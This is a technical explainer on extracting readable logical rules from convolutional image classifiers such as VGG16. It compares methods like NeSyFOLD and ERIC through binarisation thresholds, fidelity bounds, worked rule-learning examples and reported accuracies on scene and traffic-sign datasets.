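# Accuracy and interpretability in rule sets extracted from convolutional neural networks, and where accuracy is lost

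## What the rules replace in an image classifier, and how the result is judged

Rule extraction converts all or part of a trained neural network into logical rules that a person can read. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s, at first with small networks and more recently with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of network used to sort images into classes. A CNN can be very accurate, but it makes decisions by computing sums over thousands of numbers, which nobody can follow by eye. One family of methods keeps the part of the CNN that detects patterns in the image and replaces the part that makes the decision with a list of rules. This usually lowers accuracy. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) reports a test on 43 kinds of German traffic sign in which the original CNN classified 98% of the test images correctly, compared with 75% after rules replaced its final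 layers.

### From pixels to a class

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first convolutional layer applies a set of filters to this grid. A filter (some papers say "kernel") is a small block of weights learned in training, often 3 by 3 positions. At every position in the image, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers they cover and adds up the products; a further step usually turns negative sums into zero. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map, with high values where the image contains the pattern the filter responds to and low values elsewhere. The next convolutional layer's filters take the whole stack of feature maps as input, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, for instance by replacing each 2 by 2 block with its average or maximum.

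*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains a traffic-sign network small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The first convolutional layer has 16 filters, which produce 16 feature maps, and pooling halves their height and width. The second has 32 filters, and another round of pooling leaves 32 maps of 8 by 8 values. The network puts these 2,048 values in a single row and passes them to its dense layers. Each of the 128 units in the first dense layer computes a weighted sum of all 2,048 values. Each of the 43 units in the second computes a weighted sum of those 128 results, which gives one score per class of sign, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Excluding constant terms, the convolutional layers have about 5,000 weights and the dense layers about 268,000.

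Researchers who extract rules from CNNs have mostly used VGG16, a network from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group with thirteen convolutional layers and three dense layers. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the dense layers receive 512 maps of 7 by 7 values, or 25,088 numbers.

Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in later layers can respond to whole objects. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2014 that networks trained to recognise scenes develop filters in their last layers that act as object detectors.

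### The part that stays and the part that goes

Object detectors make rules possible. If one filter in the last convolutional layer responds to toilets and another to beds, a person could write a plausible rule for bathrooms without any weighted sums:

`bathroom if toilet and not bed`

Each condition in the rule is a predicate ("atom" in some papers), which is true when the corresponding filter is active. To decide whether a filter is active, the system reduces its feature map to a single number, the activation norm, and gives the filter a 1 if the norm is above a threshold and a 0 otherwise. This step is called binarisation, or "quantisation" in some papers. NeSyFOLD keeps the CNN up to and including the last convolutional layer, binarises the 512 filters, and replaces every later layer with the rule set. The truncated CNN, binarisation and rules together form a neuro-symbolic model.

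The system checks the rules from the top, and the first one whose conditions hold sets the class. A photograph of a bathroom would normally give the toilet filter a 1 and the bed filter a 0, so the rule above applies. A bedroom with an open door to its own bathroom might give both filters a 1, in which case the rule fails and the system moves on to the next.

Padalkar and colleagues give a bathroom rule close to this one. In raw form, it requires filter 54 to be active, filter 3 to be inactive, and an exception defined in a separate rule not to apply. Once the filters have labels, the first two conditions read "bathtub" and "not bed". The labels are added last and play no part in the prediction, so renaming "bed" to "wardrobe" throughout would not change how the model classifies any image. A label is a person's or an algorithm's interpretation of the images that activate a filter most strongly,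 and one filter may respond to several unrelated things.

Such rules separate the given classes but can be odd as general statements. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracted rules from a VGG16 that distinguished desert roads, forest roads and streets. One rule assigns the class "street" whenever a filter for crowds is active and a filter for grass is not. Many other places have people and no grass, but the rule works here because crowds are rare on desert and forest roads.

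The rule set works with much less information than the dense layers it replaces. The dense layers receive 25,088 continuous values and can weight a pattern differently in each part of the image. The rules have 512 true-or-false values, which don't record position, and use only a few of them. NeSyFOLD's rules used 16 different filters on average to tell bathrooms from bedrooms.

### Black boxes and parts

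The vocabulary for sorting rule-extraction methods comes from a survey that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published in 1995, long before anyone extracted rules from networks like VGG16. Their scheme has five criteria, which *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) gives as the language of the rules, the translucency of the method, the quality of the rules, the computing effort, and portability to other networks. Later surveys have mainly used translucency, which concerns how far a method reaches into the network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, set out the three options:

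- A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and finds rules that connect its inputs to its outputs. *X-TREPAN* (2015) names the TREPAN algorithm and Validity Interval Analysis as examples.
- A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit and then joins them into rules that run from input to output. The Subset algorithm does this.
- An eclectic method examines the units inside the network but produces rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

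A purely pedagogical method would be of little use on photographs because its rules would refer to pixels. A VGG16 image has about 150,000 pixel values, and a rule about the green value of one pixel means nothing to a reader. Rules about filters are easier to understand. NeSyFOLD and ERIC both use such rules, and because filters are inside the network, Padalkar and colleagues class both methods as decompositional. Townsend and colleagues more cautiously call ERIC "mostly decompositional", since the convolutional layers below the point where the rules begin remain a black box.

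Neither system derives its rules from the weights of the dense layers. Both record the binary filter values for the training images, label each row with a class, and run a learning algorithm on the resulting table. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* characterises pedagogical methods as learning rules from examples in this way. The rules are therefore decompositional in that they refer to filters inside the network, but the way they are learned is closer to pedagogical.

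The older decompositional methods also assume, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, that the units of a trained network take discrete values. But the filters of an ordinary CNN produce continuous values, which training tunes for the weighted sums in the dense layers. Extracting rules therefore requires converting these to two values afterwards.

### The test images

Most of the evidence comes from two image collections, Places and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GT43). Places is a large set of scene photographs. Townsend and colleagues chose it because scenes are easy to describe by the objects in them, and they trained networks on all ten combinations of three classes from five kinds of road scene. Padalkar and colleagues reused two of these combinations as P3.2 and P3.3 and also tested a series of indoor scenes. GT43 has 43 classes of traffic sign under varying light and weather.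 The table gives the accuracies Padalkar and colleagues report for VGG16 with its dense layers still in place.

| Set | Classes | Training images | CNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | bathroom, bedroom | 8,000 | 97% |
| P3.1 | bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 12,000 | 94% |
| P5 | the classes of P3.1, dining room, living room | 20,000 | 85% |
| P10 | the classes of P5, home office, office, waiting room, conference room, hotel room | 40,000 | 70% |
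| P3.2 | desert road, forest road, street | 12,000 | 96% |
| P3.3 | desert road, driveway, highway | 12,000 | 89% |
| GT43 | 43 traffic signs | about 21,000 | 98% |

Each Places class has 1,000 test images, so one percentage point on P2 is 20 images. The GT43 test set has about 12,600 images.

The series P2, P3.1, P5, P10 does not cleanly test the effect of the number of classes, because the later additions resemble classes already present (a hotel room is a kind of bedroom, a home office a kind of office). The CNN alone drops to 70% accuracy on P10 but reaches 98% on GT43, which has more than four times as many classes. Padalkar and colleagues suspect that the P10 photographs have fewer distinct edges, but the similarity between classes seems at least as likely to cause the drop.

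Two details of the data affect comparisons. For P10, the 2024 work on NeSyFOLD learned its rules only from the 400 training images per class (10%) about which the CNN was most confident, whereas the 2025 follow-up paper describes learning from the full training set. For GT43, the rule-extraction experiments use fewer images than the original benchmark, with about 26,000 for training and validation combined. *Deep Clustered Convolutional Kernels* (2015) reports 39,209 training images in the original.

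### Accuracy, gap, fidelity and size

Accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. The accuracy gap is the accuracy of the original CNN minus that of the neuro-symbolic model, in percentage points. For NeSyFOLD on GT43, the gap is 98 minus 75, or 23 points.

More accurate rules don't always mean a smaller gap between the rules and the CNN, because the starting networks differ. On P3.3, NeSyFOLD's rules were 79% accurate and ERIC's were 75%. Townsend and colleagues trained ERIC's VGG16 from scratch, and it reached 83.6%. For NeSyFOLD, Padalkar and colleagues started with weights trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and their network reached 89%. The gap was therefore about 9 points for ERIC and about 10 for NeSyFOLD. At least on this set, the newer system's advantage probably comes more from a better CNN than from a better conversion.

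Fidelity is the share of test images on which the neuro-symbolic model and the original CNN predict the same class, whether or not that class is correct. If both models classify 90 of 100 bathroom and bedroom images correctly, the accuracy gap is zero, but fidelity depends on which images they misclassify. It is 100% if they misclassify the same ten images, and 80% if their errors don't overlap, because they then disagree on twenty images.

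The three quantities do constrain one another. If the CNN has accuracy *c* and the neuro-symbolic model accuracy *a*, both as fractions, then

*a* + *c* − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |*c* − *a*|

The lower limit holds because two accurate models must both be right on many of the same images, and the upper limit holds because they disagree on every image that only one of them gets right. On P2, with accuracies of 97% and 92%, the fidelity of NeSyFOLD had to lie between 89% and 95%, and the reported value is 93%. High fidelity on an easy task is thus weak evidence that the rules reproduce the reasoning of the dense layers. On P10, the limits are far apart. The two models disagreed on 54% of the images, while their accuracies differed by 28 points. In the remaining disagreements, the models' correct answers offset each other or the two models chose different wrong classes.

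Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. In one experiment, they shaped the filters during training but left out the usual penalty for wrong classifications, so the dense layers never learned to classify. On P2 this CNN was 50% accurate, no better than chance. The rules on top of its filters were 94% accurate, and fidelity was 49%. The accuracy gap of minus 44 points reflects the useless baseline rather than unusually good rules. Rules learned from this CNN's predictions could hardly have reached 94%, so the actual rules must have been learned from the true classes of the training images. ERIC, by contrast, learns its rules from the CNN's predictions. A NeSyFOLD rule set is thus a new classifier on top of existing filters, and its training does not reward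 agreement with the layers it replaces.

The size of a rule set is the total number of predicates in all its rules, counting repeats. The bathroom rule with "toilet" and "not bed" has size 2. Size is the usual proxy for how hard a rule set is to read, and it differs from the number of distinct filters the rules use. On P2, ERIC's rules used 11 different predicates but had a total size of 52, while NeSyFOLD's used 16 and had a total size of only 28. On GT43, NeSyFOLD's rules had an average size of 418 and used 206 different filters, each of which needs a label before anyone can read the rules as statements about traffic signs.

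## From feature maps to true-or-false values

Before it can learn any rules, a system like NeSyFOLD has to reduce every feature map to an activation norm and every norm to a true-or-false value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses NeSyFOLD as its example of rule extraction from CNNs. For VGG16 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, the counts per image are:

| Stage | Values per image | Lost on the way to this stage |
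|---|---|---|
| Feature maps after pooling | 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 | |
| Activation norms | 512 | where each filter responded |
| Binary values | 512 | how strongly each filter responded |

Replacing each feature map with its norm reduces the number of values to 512. Binarisation keeps all 512 but converts each from a real number to a single bit.

### One number per map

ERIC uses the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values in a feature map. NeSyFOLD uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021) uses the average absolute value, which is the L1 norm divided by 49, the number of values in the map, and therefore ranks images in the same order.

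The L1 and L2 norms can rank feature maps differently. Suppose one map has the value 1 in all 49 cells, and another has a 7 in one cell and zeros everywhere else. Both have an L2 norm of 7, so NeSyFOLD, which uses L2, doesn't distinguish a faint response across the whole image from a strong response in one spot. Their L1 norms are 49 and 7. But a map with a 49 in one cell and zeros everywhere else would have the same L1 norm as the first map. Townsend and colleagues chose L1 because it gave higher fidelity in preliminary experiments, though they don't report by how much.

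Neither norm depends on the order of the values in a map's 49 cells, so a bed on the left of a photograph counts the same as a bed on the right. For scenes this is mostly harmless and may even help. It could matter more for traffic signs, where an arrowhead on the left and one on the right can belong to different classes. The filters still capture some information about arrangement, because each value in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 depends on a region of the image up to 196 pixels wide. A filter can therefore respond to "arrowhead to the left of a shaft" as a single pattern. If no filter does, the rules cannot recover the arrangement, although the dense layers could.

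It also matters whether the norm is taken before or after pooling. ERIC uses the pooled map wherever a pooling layer follows the convolutional layer. Townsend and colleagues extracted rules from each of layers 8 to 13 and found that accuracy generally rose towards the later layers, with a spike at layer 10. Of these layers, only 10 and 13 feed into max-pooling, so the spike suggests that pooling first helps. The evidence is thin, but there is a plausible mechanism. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, so the norm depends more on peaks and less on faint background. Padalkar and colleagues define NeSyFOLD's feature map as the output of the last convolutional layer and don't mention pooling. Without pooling, each map would have 14 by 14 values, and the norms would summarise 100,352 numbers instead of 25,088.

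### Three thresholds

Let *μ* be the mean of a filter's norms over the training images and *σ* their standard deviation. The filter counts as active on an image if its norm is greater than *θ*, where

- ERIC: *θ* = *μ*
- Elite BackProp: *θ* = *μ* + *σ*
- NeSyFOLD: *θ* = 0.6*μ* + 0.7*σ*

For a filter with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, the threshold is 10 in ERIC, 14 in Elite BackProp and 8.8 in NeSyFOLD. NeSyFOLD's threshold is always lower than Elite BackProp's. It is lower than ERIC's when the standard deviation is less than four sevenths of the mean, and higher when the standard deviation is greater than that. Each system computes its thresholds once from the training images and reuses them on the test images.

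Elite BackProp is primarily a training method, and the paper uses the threshold above to test how well rules can approximate the resulting networks. It is unclear from the paper whether *μ* and *σ* are computed for each filter or for the whole layer. If they were computed for a whole layer with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, a filter whose values ranged from 1 to 3 would never be active, however well its small variations matched the classes. ERIC and NeSyFOLD avoid this by giving each filter its own threshold, so doubling all of a filter's norms doubles its threshold and leaves its bits unchanged.

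A bit thus records whether a filter responded strongly to an image relative to its responses across the training set. Adding kitchens to a training set of bathrooms and bedrooms lowers the mean norm of a filter that responds to toilets, which changes its threshold. Some bathroom photographs may then get a different bit even though the filter itself is the same.

None of the formulas uses the classes. The value that best separates bathrooms from bedrooms may be 12 for one filter and 7 for another, but the threshold depends only on the overall mean and spread. The weights 0.6 and 0.7 were chosen by hand, and Padalkar and colleagues kept them for every data set in the 2025 follow-up paper.

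### Different images, identical bits

Suppose two filters each have a mean norm of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Their norms are 12 and 9 on a photograph of a bathroom, and 9 and 12 on a photograph of a bedroom. NeSyFOLD's threshold for both filters is 8.8, so both photographs get the bits 1 and 1 and can't be distinguished by these two filters' bits. Simply comparing the two norms would separate them, because the first norm is larger for the bathroom and the second is larger for the bedroom.

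ERIC's threshold of 10 happens to separate this pair, giving 1 and 0 for the bathroom and 0 and 1 for the bedroom. Elite BackProp's threshold of 14 gives 0 and 0 for both. But any threshold will give some different images the same bits. With ERIC's, an image with norms of 12 and 11 gets the same bits as one with norms of 11 and 12. Two thresholds, one per filter, can only divide the plane of possible norms into four rectangles, and the line where the two norms are equal runs diagonally through two of them. A weighted sum can use that diagonal as a boundary, which is one reason the dense layers can do more with the same filters.

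Collisions put a ceiling on accuracy. Any classifier that receives only the bits must assign the same class to all images with the same bit pattern. For a given pattern, it gets the images of that class right and the others wrong, so the best it can do is choose the commonest class. Adding up over all patterns *b* and classes *c* gives

best possible accuracy = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> max<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*b*, *c*)

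where *P*(*b*, *c*) is the probability that an image has pattern *b* and belongs to class *c*. Suppose that bathrooms and bedrooms are equally common and the two filters divide them like this:

| Bits | Bathroom | Bedroom | Contribution to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 1, 0 | 22% | 3% | 22% |
| 0, 1 | 3% | 27% | 27% |
| 0, 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

No rule set that uses only these two filters can do better than 74%, no matter how long it is or which algorithm learns it. If comparing the two norms separated all the images in the first row, that row would contribute 35% instead of 20%, and this limit would rise to 89%.

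Adding another filter can have a similar effect. Suppose a third bit splits the first row into one group with 18% bathrooms and 2% bedrooms, and another with 2% bathrooms and 13% bedrooms. The row now contributes 31%, and the ceiling is 85%. An extra bit can never lower the ceiling, because a classifier can ignore it. Rules can therefore make up for coarse bits by using more of them, but this makes the rule set larger. Townsend and colleagues observed this trade-off in ERIC. When they let its rules grow from the shortest setting to the longest, accuracy, fidelity and rule set size all increased.

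With all 512 bits, the ceiling hardly constrains anything. There are 2<sup>512</sup> possible patterns and P2 has only 8,000 training images, so few images are likely to share a complete pattern. If none did, the formula would give 100% on the training set even if the classes had been assigned at random. The ceiling becomes informative when a rule set uses few bits. Eight filters allow only 256 patterns, so 8,000 images average 31 per pattern, and any mixture of classes within a pattern causes errors.

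Padalkar and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on datasets with more classes to the binarisation of more filters. This can't be literally right, because the system binarises all 512 filters whether there are two classes or 43. With more classes, however, the classification needs information from more filters, and there are more boundaries that the bits may fail to reproduce. The resulting loss of accuracy has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the ceiling alone.

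### One cluster or two

How much information a threshold discards depends on how a filter's norms are distributed. The table compares three invented filters, each with a mean norm of 10. For each formula, it shows the threshold and, in brackets, the share of images on which the filter is active.

| Norms of the filter | ERIC | Elite BackProp | NeSyFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 4 | 10 (50%) | 14 (16%) | 8.8 (62%) |
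| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 10 (50%) | 11 (16%) | 6.7 (over 99.9%) |
| 0 on 80% of images, 50 on the rest | 10 (20%) | 30 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

In the last row, every norm is either 0 or 50, and the standard deviation is 20. The three thresholds range from 10 to 30, but they all fall between the two values and so produce the same bits. Converting these norms to bits loses almost no information, because they already take only two values. Even if the norms varied a little around 0 and 50, hardly any image would be close enough to the threshold for a small change in the photograph to flip the bit.

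A single cluster has no natural place for a threshold, and any threshold near the middle falls where images are densest. With a standard deviation of 4, switching between NeSyFOLD's threshold and Elite BackProp's changes the bit for 46% of all images. Under NeSyFOLD's formula, two nearly identical photographs with norms of 8.7 and 8.9 get different bits, while photographs with norms of 8.9 and 20 get the same bit.

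The middle row shows a different failure. If a filter's norms vary little compared with their mean, NeSyFOLD's threshold falls far below nearly all of them, and the bit is almost always 1. The filter is then useless in the rules, even if its small variations follow the classes perfectly.

A threshold separates two clusters only if it falls between them, and the formulas also differ in whether it does. Suppose a filter's norm is a fixed value *h* on a share *p* of images and 0 on the rest. The norm's mean is then *ph*, and its standard deviation is *h*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). ERIC's threshold always lies between 0 and *h*, and NeSyFOLD's never exceeds about 0.76*h*. Elite BackProp's threshold, the mean plus one standard deviation, reaches *h* when *p* is one half and exceeds it for larger shares below 1. A filter that responded perfectly to one of two equally common classes would therefore never count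 as active under Elite BackProp's formula.

Kasioumis and colleagues worked with three and six classes, where a filter for a single class is safely below this limit. But they also wanted classes to share filters, such as one tree filter for several kinds of road. If such a filter responded equally to two of their three road classes, and the classes were equally common, the threshold would be about 1.14*h*. Real norms vary, so the filter would still count as active on the images with the most prominent trees, but many other images with trees would get a 0.

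NeSyFOLD's formula can set the threshold too low because it multiplies the mean by 0.6. If a filter's norm is 10 on half the images and 14 on the other half, the mean is 12, the standard deviation is 2, and the threshold is 8.6. Both clusters lie above it, so the bit is always 1. The formula works best when an inactive filter's norm is close to zero.

Ordinary training does not specifically encourage a filter's norms to form two clusters, because the dense layers can treat a norm of 9 as slight evidence for a class and a norm of 12 as slightly stronger evidence. In the 2025 paper, Padalkar and colleagues argue that binarising such outputs after training causes the information loss, and they propose training filters towards 0 and 1 instead.

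The bell curves in the table are still a simplification. Kasioumis and colleagues measured lifetime kurtosis, which is high when a filter responds weakly to most images and very strongly to a few. For an ordinary VGG16, it was 32 on road scenes and 17 on photographs of animals, far above the value for a bell curve (0 or 3, depending on the convention). This suggests that the norms of many filters have a long tail of strong responses. Images far out in the tail are easy to binarise, but the tail isn't a second cluster, and there may be no gap between it and the mass of weaker responses.

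Poorly trained filters make the bits less reliable. According to the preprint of the NeSyFOLD paper, by Padalkar and colleagues, the CNN's weak performance on P10 added noise to the bits, so they learned the P10 rules only from the images on which the CNN was most confident. This selection removes many ambiguous images from the rule learner's table, but the test set still includes ambiguous images.

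### Averaging similar filters before the threshold

Several filters in the last layer often respond to the same thing. Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, use this overlap to obtain better bits from a network that is already trained. Their system, NeSyFOLD-G, adds a grouping step before the threshold:

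1. For each filter, it finds the ten images with the highest norms.
2. On each of these images, it compares the filter's feature map with the map of every other filter by cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of corresponding cells, divided by the product of the two L2 norms. It is 1 if the maps have the same shape, even if one is much stronger, and 0 if the filters respond in entirely different places.
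3. It averages the ten similarities and puts every filter with an average above 0.8 into the group.
4. It takes the mean of the group's norms on each image and applies the 0.6 and 0.7 formula to these means.

Each filter defines one group, so there are still 512 bits, and a filter can belong to many groups. Filter A can be in filter B's group without B being in A's, because the ten images depend on the filter that defines the group. The comparison also partly uses position, which the norms discard, so two filters that respond to the same images but in different places aren't grouped together.

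Averaging should help if the filters in a group respond to the same pattern with independent errors. Suppose a filter's norm is 14 on average when the pattern is present and 6 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 4 in both cases. A threshold of 10 then gives the wrong bit on 16% of images. The mean of four such filters has a standard deviation of 2, so the two clusters overlap less and the error falls to about 2%. However, filters in one network tend to make errors on the same difficult images, so the real gain is probably much smaller. Because the system averages the raw norms, a filter with generally high values can also dominate its group.

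Padalkar and Gupta compared the two systems with VGG16 on the seven datasets already described and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Set | Accuracy, NeSyFOLD | Accuracy, NeSyFOLD-G | Size, NeSyFOLD | Size, NeSyFOLD-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 92% | 93% | 28 | 11 |
| P3.1 | 84% | 86% | 49 | 31 |
| P3.2 | 92% | 92% | 26 | 18 |
| P3.3 | 79% | 80% | 60 | 53 |
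| P5 | 64% | 65% | 131 | 83 |
| P10 | 20% | 30% | 78 | 184 |
| GT43 | 75% | 76% | 418 | 320 |
| MNIST | 91% | 90% | 271 | 216 |

Excluding P10, grouping reduced the size of the rule sets by 12% to 61%. Accuracy changed by at most two points, which variation between runs could explain. On P2, the rules used an average of 8 different groups, compared with 16 single filters, and were at least as accurate, so each bit must have carried more relevant information. But the accuracy gap hardly changed, narrowing only from 23 points to 22 on GT43. Either the filters' errors were too similar to cancel out, or much of the loss comes from something other than noise in individual bits. Although the rules are shorter, each predicate now depends on the average of a group of filters, which is harder to describe than a single filter.

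The results for P10 are hard to interpret because some runs produced no rules. The rule learner received all 40,000 training images in these experiments and found no usable bits in two of NeSyFOLD's five runs and one of NeSyFOLD-G's. The large variation between runs suggests that the averages count these failures as zero. If so, the successful runs averaged about 33% accuracy without grouping and 38% with it, and much of the apparent ten-point gain comes from NeSyFOLD-G's one additional successful run. Padalkar and Gupta also attribute NeSyFOLD-G's larger rule sets on P10 to NeSyFOLD's failed runs, but the same correction still gives about 130 predicates without grouping and 230 with it, so the failures explain only part of the difference. Selecting training images worked better than grouping filters, as NeSyFOLD without grouping reached 42% accuracy with 131 predicates when Padalkar and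 colleagues learned the rules from only the most confident 10% of images.

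## From true-or-false values to a rule set

Binarisation leaves a table with one row per training image, a true-or-false column for each filter and a final column for the class. ERIC and NeSyFOLD use different algorithms to turn this table into rules. Eight invented images and three filters are enough to run both by hand:

| Image | bed | toilet | sink | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | bedroom |
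| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | bedroom |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | bedroom |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | bedroom |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | bathroom |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | bathroom |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | bathroom |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | kitchen |

Image 4 shows a bedroom with an open door to its bathroom, and a pile of towels in image 5 activates the bed filter. ERIC learns from the CNN's predictions, so we assume that the CNN classified all eight images correctly.

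### ERIC's decision tree

ERIC grows a decision tree, which splits the images by one filter at a time. At each node it looks for the filter that leaves the least mixed groups, as measured by Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub><sup>2</sup>

Here *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of class *c* in a group, so a group with only one class has an impurity of 0. Each split produces two groups, and their average impurity, weighted by size, is 0.367 for the bed filter, 0.375 for the toilet filter and 0.5 for the sink filter. The tree therefore splits on the bed filter first and repeats the procedure within each group. Where the bed filter is active, the toilet and sink filters tie. Taking the toilet filter first and then the sink filter separates image 4 from image 5. Where the bed filter is inactive, the toilet filter separates the bathrooms from the kitchen. Each path through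 the tree becomes a rule:

```
bathroom if bed and toilet and sink
bedroom  if bed and toilet and not sink
bedroom  if bed and not toilet
bathroom if not bed and toilet
kitchen  if not bed and not toilet
```

These five rules have a total size of 12.

Townsend and colleagues based the algorithm on C4.5, a decision-tree learner, but replaced its entropy measure with Gini impurity because this slightly improved fidelity in preliminary tests. They control rule length with two settings. A depth setting of *d* allows up to *d* + 1 conditions per rule, and they tried values from 1 to 5. The stopping ratio ends a branch when it receives less than 1% of the images at the node above. This limit is weak, since a branch can continue with only two of a node's 200 images, so the depth setting probably limits rule length more. ERIC labels a leaf that contains several classes with the most common one. Finally,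 it merges rules that differ only in whether one condition is negated, so "street if crowd and wall" and "street if crowd and not wall" become "street if crowd".

At depth 5, the ten road-scene rule sets contained between 25 and 36 rules, with just over five conditions per rule on average.

### Defaults and exceptions

NeSyFOLD uses FOLD-SE-M, the multi-class version of an algorithm for ordinary tables such as census records. Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, explain its default rules with birds:

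```
flies if bird and not abnormal
abnormal if penguin
```

The first rule is a default, and the second defines its exceptions. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, for instance if some penguins can fly.

In these rules, "not abnormal" holds whenever no rule establishes that the bird is abnormal, which logicians call negation as failure. An answer set program is a set of rules that can use this kind of negation, and an answer set is a collection of conclusions that the rules support. Some programs have more than one answer set. For example, the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" support either p alone or q alone. In a stratified program, the rules can be arranged in layers so that "not" applies only to predicates that lower layers have already settled. Such a program has exactly one answer set, so the same bits always lead to the same conclusions. *FOLD-RM* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta,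 2022) restricts its rules in this way so that a simple, fast interpreter can run them.

FOLD-SE-M combines the rule learner from FOLD-SE with the treatment of multiple classes from FOLD-RM:

1. It picks the commonest class among the remaining images. Images of this class are positive and all others are negative.
2. It starts with a rule that covers every image and adds the condition with the best score. Images that fail the condition drop out.
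3. It keeps adding conditions until the negative images still covered number at most *ratio* times the positive ones, or no useful condition is left.
4. If negative images remain after the ratio test is met, it swaps the two groups and runs the same procedure on the covered images. The resulting rules describe the exceptions.
5. If the finished rule covers fewer than *tail* positive images, it discards the rule and stops. Otherwise it adds the rule to the list, removes the images the rule covers and returns to step 1.

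The score depends on how many images a condition gets right and wrong. The formula that Wang and Gupta print doesn't reproduce the values in their own worked example, but this one does:

score = −(√(*TP* × *FP*) + √(*TN* × *FN*)) / *N*

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of positive and negative images that satisfy the condition, *FN* and *TN* are the numbers that don't, and *N* is the total. The best possible score is 0. In the worked example, the algorithm also rules out any condition that is wrong more often than it is right.

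### The eight images by hand

In this example, the ratio is 0.5 and the tail is 1. Bedrooms are the most common class, so images 1 to 4 are positive and images 5 to 8 are negative. The condition "bed" covers all four bedrooms and one bathroom, so it scores −√4/8 = −0.25. "Not toilet" and "not sink" each miss one bedroom and include one negative image, so each scores −0.43. The algorithm chooses "bed" because it has the highest score.

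The rule now covers four positive images and one negative. The negatives number less than half the positives, so the algorithm stops adding conditions and looks for exceptions. It swaps the positive and negative images, which makes image 5 the only positive and images 1 to 4 negative. "Toilet" and "sink" tie at −0.2, and the algorithm takes "toilet" because it comes first. "Toilet" also covers image 4, and one negative is more than half of one positive, so the algorithm adds "sink". The exception then covers only image 5.

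The first rule accounts for images 1 to 4. Among the others, bathrooms are the commonest class, and "toilet" separates all three from the kitchen. Only image 8 remains. "Not bed", "not toilet" and "sink" fit it equally well, and the algorithm again takes the first. The finished rule set has a size of 6:

```
bedroom  if bed and not exception
bathroom if toilet
kitchen  if not bed
exception if toilet and sink
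```

Suppose a new photograph activates all three filters. The bed condition in the first rule holds, but its exception also holds, so the rule fails. The second rule then applies and classifies the photograph as a bathroom. The interpreter can print these steps as a justification for the prediction.

If none of the three filters is active, the first two rules fail and the last one assigns the class "kitchen", although the training images provide little support for this. If the algorithm had broken the last tie in favour of "sink", no rule would have applied. Wang and colleagues treat such an image as unclassified, so it can't count as correct. A decision tree avoids this problem because every path ends in a class.

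Published rule sets contain similar catch-alls. In a 2023 workshop paper on NeSyFOLD, Padalkar and colleagues present a rule set whose last class rule assigns "forest road" to any image in which a certain road filter is inactive. The rule makes little sense alone, but it works as a guess about the few images that no earlier rule covered.

### How ratio and tail shorten the rules

A higher ratio lets the algorithm stop adding conditions to a rule while the rule still covers more negative images. At a ratio of 0.5, up to a third of the training images that a rule covers can be negative when it stops growing. The main part of the rule is then shorter and covers more positive images, so the algorithm needs fewer rules but has to find more exceptions. If it can't find any, the errors remain. A low ratio leaves fewer exceptions to find, but the algorithm adds more conditions to each rule. Each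 condition may also exclude some positive images, which then need further rules.

The tail has a more direct effect. In the example, a tail of 2 would remove the exception, which covers only image 5, and the kitchen rule, which covers only image 8. Two rules would remain, "bedroom if bed" and "bathroom if toilet". The size would drop from 6 to 2, and the accuracy on the eight images would drop from 100% to 75% because image 5 would be classified as a bedroom and image 8 would have no class.

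On real data, rules that cover few examples often contribute nothing. Wang and Gupta used FOLD-R++, the predecessor of FOLD-SE, to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It produced nine rules, of which the first two covered 5,427 test records and the other seven covered three in total. FOLD-SE reached the same 85% accuracy with two rules.

FOLD-R++ used an average of 39 predicates over 18 tables, and the new score reduced this to 19. FOLD-SE, which adds the tail and a few new kinds of comparison, used an average of 9 over those tables and one more. Average accuracy was 88% in all three cases. The new score made almost no difference when Wang and Gupta used it to grow decision trees, and they don't know why. With more than two classes, the shorter rules were sometimes less accurate. On a table of nursery-school applications, FOLD-RM was 96% accurate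 with 142 predicates, while FOLD-SE-M was 92% accurate with 40.

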